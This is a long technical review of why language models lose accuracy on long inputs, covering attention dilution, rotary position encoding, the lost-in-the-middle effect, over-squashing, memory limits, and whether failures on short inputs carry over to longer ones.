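The conventional search system compares the question with each document separately, so documents don't compete for attention. Its score still falls by about 20 points, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. The original model's score falls by 96 points, so most of its loss must have another cause. Scaling the attention scores recovers more than half of the loss. So does the shortlist, which is based on the model's attention scores partway through its layers. It limits how many documents compete in the layers that follow.

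Gollapudi and colleagues also looked inside the original model, using another question set, MS MARCO. The right document's contribution to the output of one late attention layer was 91% as large as the whole output with 500 documents, but only 1% as large with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only about a third, so the layer was still passing on plenty of information, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

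The model also got worse at identifying the right document, which dilution in that layer can't explain by itself. Dilution alone would lower the right document's weight but leave it in first place. With 500 documents, at least one head in the layer gave the right document the top score for 98% of questions. That fell to 51% with 2,500 documents and 8% with 10,000. Diluted attention in earlier layers may have damaged the rankings in this one, or there may have been more documents that could plausibly score highest.

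Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash, without any special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO as the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000. Conventional search fell almost as far on the same questions, from 95.5% to 20.2%, so the difficulty of searching a larger collection, rather than dilution, could explain most of Gemini's loss. The detailed evidence for dilution comes from two small models trained only for this task.

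### Steady attention can still miss the evidence

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, compared several attention designs in small models with 345 million parameters. They trained every model on 8,000-token inputs and tested it on much longer ones. The designs in the table below all used the same position encoding.

The table gives the change between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens in entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread. It also shows how often each model retrieved a single planted item.

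| Attention design | Change in entropy | Found at 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.64 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| DashAttention | 1.38 | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.31 | 89% | 25% | 9% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Full attention spread out the most and eventually failed completely, as expected if dilution is the cause. When Hu and colleagues scaled the attention scores with the log of the input length, entropy changed half as much and the model recovered some of its lost retrieval ability.

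Dilution less easily explains why Native Sparse Attention lost most of its accuracy by 32,000 tokens. It divides the input into blocks and attends to a fixed number of them, so its attention stayed nearly as steady as that of HiLS, which also has a fixed limit. But on longer inputs it ranked the block with the evidence first much less often, while HiLS kept choosing well. Preventing dilution is therefore not enough if the model attends to the wrong part of the input.

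### How rotary encoding represents distance

Rotary encoding divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs, and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The contribution of one pair to the attention score is

length of the query's arrow × length of the key's arrow × cos(a + speed × distance)

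where a is the angle between the two arrows before turning, and distance is the number of positions between the tokens.

Some pairs turn full circle within a few tokens, which lets a model pick out the previous word. Others need tens of thousands of tokens. If a pair needs 60,000 tokens and the model trains on inputs of at most 8,000, distance turns that pair by at most 48 degrees during training. In an input of 16,000 tokens, the pair can turn by up to 96 degrees, and the model hasn't been trained to interpret its angles beyond 48 degrees.

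This can make retrieval fail abruptly. Hu and colleagues found that a small model with full attention and ordinary rotary encoding retrieved a planted item every time at 8,000 tokens, the length of its training inputs, and never at 16,000. They then applied YaRN, which slows the rotations so that longer distances produce familiar angles. Without retraining, retrieval rose to 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. YaRN also sharpens attention, so part of the improvement may have come from attention being less diluted.

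The adjustment helped much less with variable tracking, which requires the model to follow a chain of assignments such as "x2 = x1". The model scored 42% at 8,000 tokens, and with YaRN it scored 21% at 16,000 and 1% at 128,000. A model that regains access to distant tokens may still be unable to connect several of them.

Removing the position encoding isn't a reliable solution either. Hu and colleagues trained a HiLS model without one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score at 8,000 tokens rose from 82.3% to 88.7%, while its score at 128,000 tokens fell from 42.0% to 1.0%. Over the same period, a separate program became better at predicting each token's position from the model's internal numbers, which shows that the model had learned positions without the encoding. This is consistent with the model having learned position patterns that work only within 8,000 tokens.

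### Distances that are rare in training

Developers usually train a long-context model on some long inputs, so the angles within its context window aren't completely new to it, but they may still be rare. An input of L tokens has L − i pairs of tokens that are i positions apart. An input of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbors but only one pair at a distance of 2,047. About a quarter of its pairs are at least 1,024 tokens apart, and only about a sixteenth are at least 1,536 apart.

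*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that real training data is even more lopsided, because many documents are short. In SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text, the shares were below 20% and 5%. The paper argued that models handle long distances badly because their training includes so few examples of them.

To test this, they trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on inputs of up to 2,000 tokens and one on inputs of up to 4,000. They repeatedly measured the longest input from which each model could still retrieve at least two of four planted numbers. The model trained on longer inputs reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. Their theory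 predicts this match, although the result comes from only two models.

An and colleagues then developed STRING, a method that avoids rare distances without retraining. It leaves the distances to nearby tokens unchanged but makes distant tokens appear closer. In an input of 128,000 tokens, for example, it encodes a token 100,000 positions back as if it were about 57,000 back. Some tokens then share the same apparent distance, but the model no longer uses the distances that were rare in training.

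The table shows scores on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The score without STRING comes first.

| Model | Retrieval | Variable tracking | Aggregation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 94.0 | 70.4 → 88.1 | 36.2 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9 → 92.7 | 59.2 → 95.6 | 39.8 → 50.0 | 66.6 → 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.0 → 91.2 | 79.0 → 98.4 | 70.3 → 83.7 | 53.7 → 84.6 |

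This is strong evidence that poorly represented distances cause errors. The text, model and number of tokens are the same in both conditions, so only the change in apparent distances can explain the higher scores. Variable tracking improved greatly in all three models, as one would expect if they had been failing to connect distant tokens. Aggregation improved much less in the two Llama models, and both still scored 50% or lower, so most of their errors on that kind of task must have other causes.

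It's less certain that long distances are hard because of a lack of training on them, since STRING would also help if they were harder for some other reason. But An and colleagues found that most retrieval failures in 13 open models involved items in the first third of the input, which is furthest from the question and relies on the distances that are rarest in training.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) later tested STRING on Qwen2.5-7B, with mixed results. The model's average score rose from 28.5% to 33.1% on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the evidence have few words in common. Its score barely changed on a question-answering task (79.6% and 79.4%) and fell from 83.5% to 76.6% when it had to retrieve several values. The paper's own method, which adjusts the rotary encoding to suit the question, raised the NoLiMa score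 to 46.1% and the score for several values to 93.4%. Changing the distances can therefore improve accuracy, but a fixed change can also reduce it on some tasks.

### Is the middle of the input still a weak spot?

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that accuracy followed a U shape, with better results for evidence near either end of the input than for evidence in the middle. If distance were the only problem, accuracy would be lowest for evidence at the start when the question comes at the end. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that in large models, accuracy is usually better near the end than near the start.

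*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (Esmi, Nezhad-Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models had largely overcome this problem. The researchers gave Grok-4, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 up to 20,000 Twitter posts, or about 300,000 tokens. Half of the posts carried a label for depression, and the models had to list those posts. The researchers based their conclusion on a colored map of each model's hits and misses in a single run.

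The map is weak evidence because the models' accuracy on the full set was between 50% and 53%, and random guessing would give 50%. About 95% of the posts that GPT-5 listed were correct, but with an accuracy of 53% at most, it can have found only about 630 of the 10,000 depressive posts. A model that misses more than 90% of the posts throughout the input can show no special weakness in the middle without having solved the problem. Grok-4 found most of its posts near the beginning. Esmi and colleagues also list GPT-4's context window as 32,000 tokens, so it couldn't have read the whole set at once.

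In October 2026, a test with a clearer design found that the U shape persists. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between given options instead of writing text. The test used BABILong, which hides the sentences of a simple story among passages from books. The inputs were 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long, and the researchers grouped the questions by the position of the sentence that contained the answer. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the input.

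Jev still answered 80.4% of those questions correctly, so "lost" is an exaggeration. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that models can still use the middle of an input even when they have difficulty with it, and that deleting it can remove the answer. But the models had trouble with the middle even though the inputs that Duan and colleagues used were short by current standards.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports the same U shape in every setup it tested, on much longer user histories of more than 400,000 tokens. However, users may have repeated their oldest preferences many times since, which would make those preferences easier to recall. In Chroma's test of 18 models, by contrast, accuracy was about the same at 11 positions. Some recent models are therefore still less accurate on some tasks when the relevant information is in the middle of the input, but this is not true of every model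 and task.

The position of relevant information can affect accuracy more than the length of the input. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a small test in which one model answered 40 questions. Moving the relevant document within a set of 20 changed accuracy more than raising the number of documents from 10 to 30 did. When the relevant document came first, accuracy barely changed as the set grew.

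### Information squeezed into the last token

A model predicts the next token from its final representation of the last token, a list of numbers that stays the same length however long the input is. Everything the model needs from the input has to reach that list. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) studies how information can be lost on the way, an effect called over-squashing.

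They proved a limit on how strongly each input token can influence the final representation. The limit depends on the number of routes from the token to the final representation and the attention weights along each route. A token can pass information only to itself and to later tokens, so early tokens have more routes. In a three-layer model with five tokens, for example, the first token has 15 routes to the final representation and the last token has one.

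If only the number of routes mattered, the model would be most likely to miss the last token, so this theory doesn't predict that it will miss distant tokens. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to favor recent text, which offsets the last token's disadvantage. The extra routes from the start and the learned preference for the end could together partly explain the U shape.

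The proof treats the attention weights as independent of the input, even though the purpose of attention is to choose weights that suit the input. It also gives only an upper limit on a token's influence. A token with a high limit may still have little influence in practice, so the theory can't predict how accurate a model will be on a particular file.

A second proof compares an input with a copy of it in which the last token is repeated. As the inputs grow, their final representations get closer together. Computers store representations with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer distinguish the two inputs. The proof assumes that the effect of position fades to nothing with distance. Rotary encoding doesn't strictly meet this condition, because the arrows keep turning at any distance.

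Barbero and colleagues nevertheless measured the effect in Gemma 7B, which uses rotary encoding. With a string of ones, the difference between the two representations was close to the limit of precision after about 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart.

They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a single zero. It started to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. The task was much easier when the zero was at the start and the model had to give the first digit. A hint to check carefully helped, which suggests that the information about the zero hadn't disappeared completely.

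These results are most relevant to very repetitive inputs, such as a sensor log with the same reading on thousands of lines, and less relevant to daily share prices, which vary much more. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) also notes that this loss of distinct representations disproportionately affects the last token, so it doesn't explain mistakes about records near the start of a file well.

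### How much a model has to store

A model could also miss a distant link because it no longer has the information. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, worked out how much a model must store. They divided passages of text into two halves and estimated their mutual information, which is how much knowing one half reduces uncertainty about the other. In books and Wikipedia articles, it grew with the length L of the passage according to a power law:

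mutual information ∝ L^β, with β between 0 and 1

If β were 0.8, for example, a passage ten times as long would have about 6.3 times as much information connecting its halves.

They then proved that a model can't capture more of this information than it has room to store:

information captured ≤ C × size of the stored history + log(vocabulary size)

where C is a constant. The stored history must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β. An ordinary Transformer meets this condition automatically, because it keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its store grows in direct proportion to L. Recurrent networks and similar designs such as Mamba compress the past into a store of fixed size, which will eventually be too small unless developers make the model larger.

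Their experiments agreed with the theory. On 4,096-token passages from old books, a small GPT-2 model (a Transformer) and a Mamba model of about the same size predicted the early tokens equally well, but GPT-2 predicted the later ones better. When a larger GPT-2 model was compared with a Mamba model more than twice its size, Mamba predicted the early tokens better, but GPT-2 had caught up by the end.

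The theory largely rules out a lack of storage as the explanation for ordinary Transformers' errors. It leaves the other explanations open, because a model may not use what it has stored. When an ordinary Transformer gives the wrong price for a day near the start of a file, it still has the keys and values for that day's record, so the error is in finding the record or using it.

The *L²M* paper also explains why links between individual tokens are a poor measure of long-range dependencies. In a text that repeats one word throughout, any two words are perfectly related at any distance, yet a model needs only the previous word to predict the next. Conversely, the first half of a list of random numbers contains no information about the second, but a model still has to keep every number in case a later question is about it. A law based on ordinary English text is therefore a poor guide to how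 much a model must store for numeric questions.

### Losses that distance can't explain

Missed long-range dependencies are a convincing explanation when a model must connect distant items to answer. Changing only the apparent distances raised Llama 3.1 70B's variable-tracking score by 36 points. In a smaller Llama model, moving the evidence next to the question removed more than half of the accuracy loss that Du and colleagues measured on variable sums.

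The explanation is much less convincing for the NumericBench results it was meant to explain. An and colleagues found that retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B got significantly worse at distances above about 90,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested the same model on inputs of at most 37,000 tokens, and the long number lists had only 6,600. Rare distances can't be the reason for the lower scores on those lists unless number lists are much more sensitive to distance than planted numbers.

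Dilution doesn't fit the pattern of losses well either. To keep the same weight, the relevant token's lead has to grow by about 2.1 when a number list grows from 810 to 6,600 tokens, but by only 0.7 when a weather file doubles in length. Dilution should therefore lower scores more on number lists, but the average retrieval score of the 2024 models fell by 21 points on weather records and by only 6 on number lists. The two kinds of data differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out dilution, but something else must have had a larger effect.

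Counting is difficult because attention produces a weighted average, and the average of ten ones is the same as the average of a thousand ones. This problem has nothing to do with distance. Barbero and colleagues proved that a Transformer can't count its tokens if it has no position encoding and lets every token attend to every other. Real models have other ways to estimate length, but averaging still makes counting harder. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to count long strings of ones, its most common answer was 100, whatever the true number was.

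Models also misread numbers in very short inputs, such as NumericBench's 50-character strings of mixed letters and digits. These errors add up as a file gets longer. The way tokenizers split numbers is a more plausible cause than a failure to connect distant parts of the text.

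## Does failing on short inputs mean failing on long ones?

A model that miscounts numbers in a few lines of text will probably miscount them in a long file too. Li and colleagues concluded from NumericBench that a model that does badly on short inputs is unlikely to do well on long ones. This claim could mean three different things.

The claim that short-input failures predict long-input failures could mean that if a model gets a question wrong in a short input, it will get the same question wrong in a longer one. It could also mean that if a model scores badly on the short form of a task, such as finding the lowest price in a list, it will score badly on the long form. Or it could mean that models that do worse than others on short inputs will also do worse than them on long ones.

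Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly with short inputs and 50 with long ones. Its mediocre performance on the task carried over to long inputs, but its failures on individual questions may not have, because it may have answered a different 50 correctly each time. Rankings between models can also change with length. A model that falls from 50% to 45% on longer inputs overtakes one that falls from 60% to 30%.

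Li and colleagues made their claim about tasks. They described how well "an LLM" performs at each length, and took the pattern as a sign that a model's basic ability to understand numbers matters. They reported only overall scores, so their results can't show what happens to a particular question when its input grows. The answer to a question may also change when data is added. For example, the day with the highest price among 300 days is often different from the one among the first 150.

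### The same questions with and without filler

Padding a question doesn't change its answer, so researchers can compare how a model does on the same question with and without it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They asked eight models each question 20 times without the filler and 20 times with it. The repetition let them estimate how often a model gets each question right, which they couldn't do from a single answer.

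Adding filler usually changed average accuracy little. GPT-5.5's score moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.6 points, after correcting for random variation. So with filler, the model lost roughly 3.4 correct answers per 100 questions and gained about 1.3.

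The largest gain was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.7% with the meaningless words in front. By the same calculation, about 11 answers per 100 changed from wrong to right, and between two and three changed from right to wrong. The model had been getting about 43 wrong, so about a quarter of its wrong answers became correct in a longer input, even though the added words contained no useful information.

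Even so, a model that fails a question on a short input usually fails it on a long one too. The 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of all the change, so accuracy on the rest stayed nearly the same. It's hard to predict which questions will change. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about a question correlated modestly with the size of the change (rank correlation 0.21) but hardly at all with its direction. On MMLU-Pro, the questions that changed mostly differed from model to model.

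The changes caused by filler also differed from one length to the next. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of filler correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A tester who finds the fragile questions at one length therefore can't assume the same ones will be fragile at another.

These models answered with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, much like the 2024 models in NumericBench, which had to reply with a single letter. When GPT-5.4 reasoned even briefly, its answers became much more stable. The experiment also didn't require models to find anything in the filler, so it is better evidence about padded questions than about long files of data.

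### Short-input accuracy as a ceiling

There is a simple argument for the claim about tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy on some kind of question never rises as the input gets longer. Then

accuracy on long inputs ≤ accuracy on short inputs

and the short score is a ceiling. A model that scores 20% on short inputs can score at most 20% on long ones, so failure carries over. A model that scores 90% could score anything from 0% to 90%, so success need not carry over.

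If this argument's premise is true, Li and colleagues' conclusion follows for any task, whether a model fails because of poor arithmetic or something else. The argument doesn't depend on numbers, distant links or how the model works internally. Confirming the conclusion would therefore do little to explain why models fail.

The premise is usually close to the truth when the extra text is irrelevant. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that as inputs grew longer, accuracy fell clearly on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, and stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, whose answers come from a single passage. Short-input accuracy was an upper limit on long-input accuracy for both question sets, but a poor estimate of it for HotpotQA. In NumericBench, too, only one of the 84 pairs of scores for the 2024 models showed a clear rise with length.

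A ceiling on each model's score doesn't determine how the models rank. In *100-LongBench*, Yang and colleagues tested four models that ranked the same on short inputs as on the average of five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. But that average includes lengths only slightly greater than the short ones, which makes agreement more likely. They also examined published scores on the RULER tasks, where the ranking did change. A 7-billion-parameter model called LWM was the weakest of four at 4,000 tokens, with 82.3%, while Phi-3-medium scored 93.3%. At 128,000 tokens, LWM had overtaken Phi-3-medium, 65.0% to 46.1%, because its score fell less.

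### Models with nothing left to lose

Many 2024 models scored near chance on NumericBench's stock and weather files. A model that is guessing can't get much worse, so we can learn little from these scores about the effect of length. The low averages of the smaller models in *LooGLE v2* are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

Measuring the relative drop doesn't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues warn that their own measure can fluctuate a lot when a model's score on short inputs is low. For example, a 3-point change due to chance is a relative change of 20% for a model that started at 15%, but less than 4% for one that started at 80%.

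When a task has no answer options, accuracy can fall to zero. In *LongProc*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on tasks that involve following a procedure over many steps. In one task, the model receives a list of connections between cities and must write out the route from one city to another. Each city on the route has exactly one onward connection, so the model only has to look up the next city each time, but a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Length here means the length of the answer, although the list of connections also grows, from about 1,200 to 12,000 tokens.

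With routes of about 2,000 tokens, 14 of the 23 models scored zero. All 14 also scored zero at the longest setting, where routes averaged 5,800 tokens. Failure on the shorter routes predicted failure on the longer ones perfectly, but only because these models' accuracy could not fall any further. One of them, GPT-4o mini, had scored 51% on routes of about 500 tokens, a drop with length that a comparison of only the two longer settings would miss.

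One way to test whether longer inputs cause failures is to start with tasks that models can do on short ones. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LongBioBench, which consists of biographies of invented people. The biographies give facts such as a person's hobby or date of birth, and the questions ask for one of these facts, the difference between two people's ages, or which of two people is older. At 2,000 tokens, almost all of the 18 models were close to perfect on almost all of the tasks. When the researchers added more biographies, lengthening the inputs to as much as 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell on nearly every task. Since the models could do the tasks on short inputs, a general inability to do them can't explain the decline.

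This design is good for measuring the effect of length, but it can't test whether failure carries over, because hardly any model fails on the short inputs. The exception is a deliberately hard task, in which the model must find any two people with a given age difference. Even some of the stronger models did poorly on it at 2,000 tokens. Adding biographies should make the task easier, because a larger group contains more suitable pairs, yet no model scored above 30% at 128,000 tokens. This supports the claim about tasks better than two chance-level scores would, because there was good reason to expect accuracy to rise.

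### How small errors add up

When a long input also contains more work, a mediocre short score can be a strong warning. The earlier calculations for NumericBench assumed a steady, independent error rate. If the model handles each of n items correctly with probability p, that assumption gives

accuracy = pⁿ

A model that gets 90% of questions right with 100 items makes about one error per 950 items. With 1,000 items, its accuracy would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A model that gets 50% right with 100 items makes about one error per 145 items, and its accuracy with 1,000 would be 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%.

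Answer options soften the fall, because a model that makes a mistake can still pick the right option by luck. If it guesses among eight options whenever it fails to work out the answer, then

score = share worked out + (1 − share worked out) ÷ 8

| Worked out with 100 items | Score with 100 items | Worked out with 1,000 items | Score with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
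| 90% | 91.3% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 56.3% | 0.1% | 12.6% |

Under this model, a language model that works out half of the answers on short lists will be guessing on lists ten times as long, even though it handles each item equally well at both lengths. A small difference in per-item reliability can also produce a large difference in scores on short lists. For example, the language models in the second and last rows both handle more than 99% of items correctly.

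The calculation fits the two reasoning models' loss of accuracy on NumericBench's number lists reasonably well, but it fails badly for the 2024 models. Those models averaged 38.3% on retrieval from short lists. Removing lucky guesses leaves about 29%, and 0.29¹⁰ is practically zero. They should therefore have been guessing on the long lists, but they averaged 32.7%.

One reason is that some questions take almost no extra work when the list grows. NumericBench's retrieval questions include "What is the index of the first even number in the list?" In a list of whole numbers, the answer is usually among the first few entries, whether the list has 100 entries or 1,000.

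If error rates stay constant, differences in difficulty always make the score on long inputs higher than the formula predicts from the average short score. A model that always gets the easy half of a test right and the hard half wrong scores 50% on short inputs and, if its error rates don't change, 50% on long ones. If every question is equally hard for it, its score falls from 50% to 0.1%. Applying the formula to an average score gives the lowest long score that constant error rates allow, and the short score is the highest. A long score between those limits is weak evidence either way about whether error rates changed. A long score below the lower limit is evidence that the model makes more errors per item as the input grows, as o3-mini seems to have done on the longer stock and weather files.

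### Do error rates stay constant?

Ye and colleagues tested the constant-error assumption on LongProc. If it holds, the logarithm of accuracy should fall in a straight line as the answer gets longer. They drew that line from each model's results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Accuracy on longer answers was generally below the line, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed it closely on two tasks.

Those two tasks were the city routes task and a task about beliefs. In the beliefs task, the model reads a story in which people and objects move between rooms, and tracks where one person thinks an object is. That person's belief changes only when they can see the object move. The published scores alone are enough for a rough version of the test. The table shows each model's expected score at the longest setting, calculated from its score at about 2,000 tokens. The longest setting was about 5,800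 tokens for routes and 7,900 for beliefs.

| Model and task | Score at 2,000 tokens | Expected at longest setting | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, routes | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| Llama 70B trained to reason, routes | 90% | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, routes | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, beliefs | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| Llama 70B trained to reason, beliefs | 59% | 12% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, beliefs | 71% | 26% | 28% |

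Each setting had only 100 problems, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. The exceptions are the Llama model's drop on routes and GPT-4o's drop on beliefs, which are too large for that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell even further, from solving all 100 belief problems at 500 tokens to solving one of 100 at 2,000. However, the scoring requires the whole written record to match exactly, so a recurring slip in how the model wrote its steps could also produce such a drop.

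The longer problems may also have been harder at each step. A model looking up the next city in a list of 12,000 tokens has more wrong cities to choose from than one with a list of 1,200. To check for a decline within a single problem, Ye and colleagues split the correct answers at the longest setting into four equal parts. They gave the models the correct text up to the start of each part and scored only what came next. Accuracy was still lower in the later parts. Mistakes in earlier parts can't explain this, and neither can the length of the list, which was the same throughout.

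When error rates rise with length, a model that fails on short inputs is even more likely to fail on long ones than the formula suggests. But LongProc is a demanding test because the model must write out every step, and every step counts. Its results may not apply to a question whose answer depends on one record in a long file.

### Does every token matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the compounding formula is wrong for most text. Some critics of language models have used a version of it to predict that long outputs must go wrong: with a 1% error rate per token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would be free of errors. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that most tokens are easy, because grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them. Only a few "key" tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connection, depend on distant information.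 They propose two error rates instead of one:

accuracy ≈ (1 − error rate on key tokens)ᵏ × (1 − error rate on other tokens)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens. If errors on the other tokens are negligible, then accuracy depends on how fast k grows. The table shows what happens when the text becomes ten times as long, from 100 tokens to 1,000.

| How the number of key tokens grows | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
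|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 90% | 50% |
| With the logarithm of length | 85% | 35% |
| With the square root of length | 72% | 11% |
| In proportion to length | 35% | 0.1% |

The evidence that key tokens are rare is fairly good. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. But their argument also requires the share of key tokens to shrink as texts grow, which is less certain. If the share stays at 9%, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the last row of the table applies. They infer that the share shrinks from methods that discard 99% of the context with little loss of accuracy, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one test.

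Whether their reply works for numeric data depends on the question. If the question asks for the price on one date, only a few tokens are decisive, however long the file is. If it asks how many days the price was above a certain level, every record is decisive, so the original formula is the better guide. This is also true of the LongProc tasks in the table above, where accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts.

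Some evidence suggests that the number of relevant items matters less for ordinary questions about documents. Qin and colleagues estimated how much accuracy changes between the 25th and 75th percentiles of input length within each task. Across 6,550 questions, accuracy fell 0.90 points more between those lengths when the answer needed a larger share of the text than a smaller one. The difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with what compounding over every relevant item would produce. However, the two lengths may not have been very far apart in some tasks.

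### Some errors grow and others don't

A single score can hide which part of a task goes wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts separately over 400 steps. At each step, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to add the numbers, copy the code and write how many records it had seen so far. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead of adding the numbers. The model's earlier answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its input.

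Serval measured the chance, at each step, that a run would make a given kind of error if it had not already made one. Unlike the share of error-free runs, this chance stays the same from step to step if the error rate is constant.

The running count was correct at all 8,000 steps across the 20 runs. The error rate for sums and codes stayed roughly constant, between 0.37% and 0.49% of steps, as the compounding formula assumes. But the error rate for duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Seven of the 20 runs had a duplicate error by step 200, and 12 of the other 13 had one by step 400.

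The model didn't get worse at recognizing recent duplicates. It missed 7 of 120 codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It did worse on repeats from longer ago, which could occur only later in a run, missing 20 of 80 at a distance of 150 steps and 8 of 80 at 300. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 cases in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. Distance may explain some of the missed repeats, but it can't explain these false reports, because the codes hadn't appeared before. The growing number of similar codes is a more natural explanation.

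A short test of this model would therefore predict its accuracy on long inputs well for the sums but poorly for duplicates. The count had been perfect, but it was wrong in all 20 runs when Serval added a block of irrelevant text before each record. Accuracy on the sums did not clearly change. These results come from one small model, with reasoning switched off, on one artificial task, so these error rates may not apply to other models. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 made far fewer errors on duplicates late in a run.

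### When a longer input helps

The ceiling argument fails when a short input lacks something the model needs. A file with one month of prices can't show when a share first passed 60 yuan if that happened in the second month. Longer histories can also make predictions easier. On the prediction tasks in *LEAPS*, some models' scores rose before they fell as the inputs got longer.

Instructions and worked examples can help too. In two search tasks, Ye and colleagues compared prompts that gave only example problems and answers with longer prompts that also showed how to carry out the search. The longer prompts generally raised accuracy, and some non-reasoning models given the full procedure did about as well as reasoning models given only the examples. A model that fails with a short prompt may therefore succeed with a longer one that explains the method.

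Scores can also rise when a "longer" problem isn't harder. In one of these tasks, the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. Ye and colleagues sorted the puzzles by how long a fixed search procedure takes to find a solution, but they scored only the solution. Qwen2.5-72B solved 37% of the puzzles in the shortest group and 61% in the next. A model that finds a solution early doesn't need the rest of the search, so the length of the search may have had little to do with how hard the puzzles were.

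Serval provides the clearest comparison of useful and useless added text. With irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. Adding a short reminder of the correct count before every record reduced this to zero, while adding neutral text of the same length raised it to 19. However, the researcher's program supplied the correct count, and a real system would need its own reliable source.

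Text that helps with one part of a task can also hurt another part. When Serval listed all the codes seen so far before each record, the model's error rate on duplicates fell by about three quarters on one of the two computers used. But the running count, which had been perfect without the list, went wrong in all 20 runs.

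## Does doing well on short inputs predict doing well on long ones?

The ceiling argument explains why failure on short inputs tends to carry over to long ones, but it doesn't establish whether success does. To find out, researchers have to compare many models at both lengths. In one 2026 comparison of 26 models, short-input tests barely predicted long-input scores. In another that year, also of 26 models, the models ranked in nearly the same order at both lengths. The results differ mainly because the models in the first comparison were very similar to each other, and because the researchers measured short-input scores at an earlier stage of training.

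### Twenty-six models built almost alike

Developers usually train a model on fairly short inputs, then adapt it to long ones in a stage called context extension. They have to choose the model's design before training begins, so they want early tests that predict how well the design will handle long inputs. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) examined whether early tests can do this. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 comparable models with 7.0 to 8.1 billion parameters each.

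Every model trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then on 10 billion more tokens in inputs of 64,000 tokens. The researchers varied four design choices, all of which developers have used in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo models:

| Design choice | What it does | Why developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the model compares them | Steadier training |
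| Grouped-query attention | Makes several attention heads share one set of keys and values | Less memory needed to run the model |
| Sliding windows | Lets tokens in three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens | Less memory needed to run the model |
| Shorter early inputs | Starts training on inputs of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 | Faster training |

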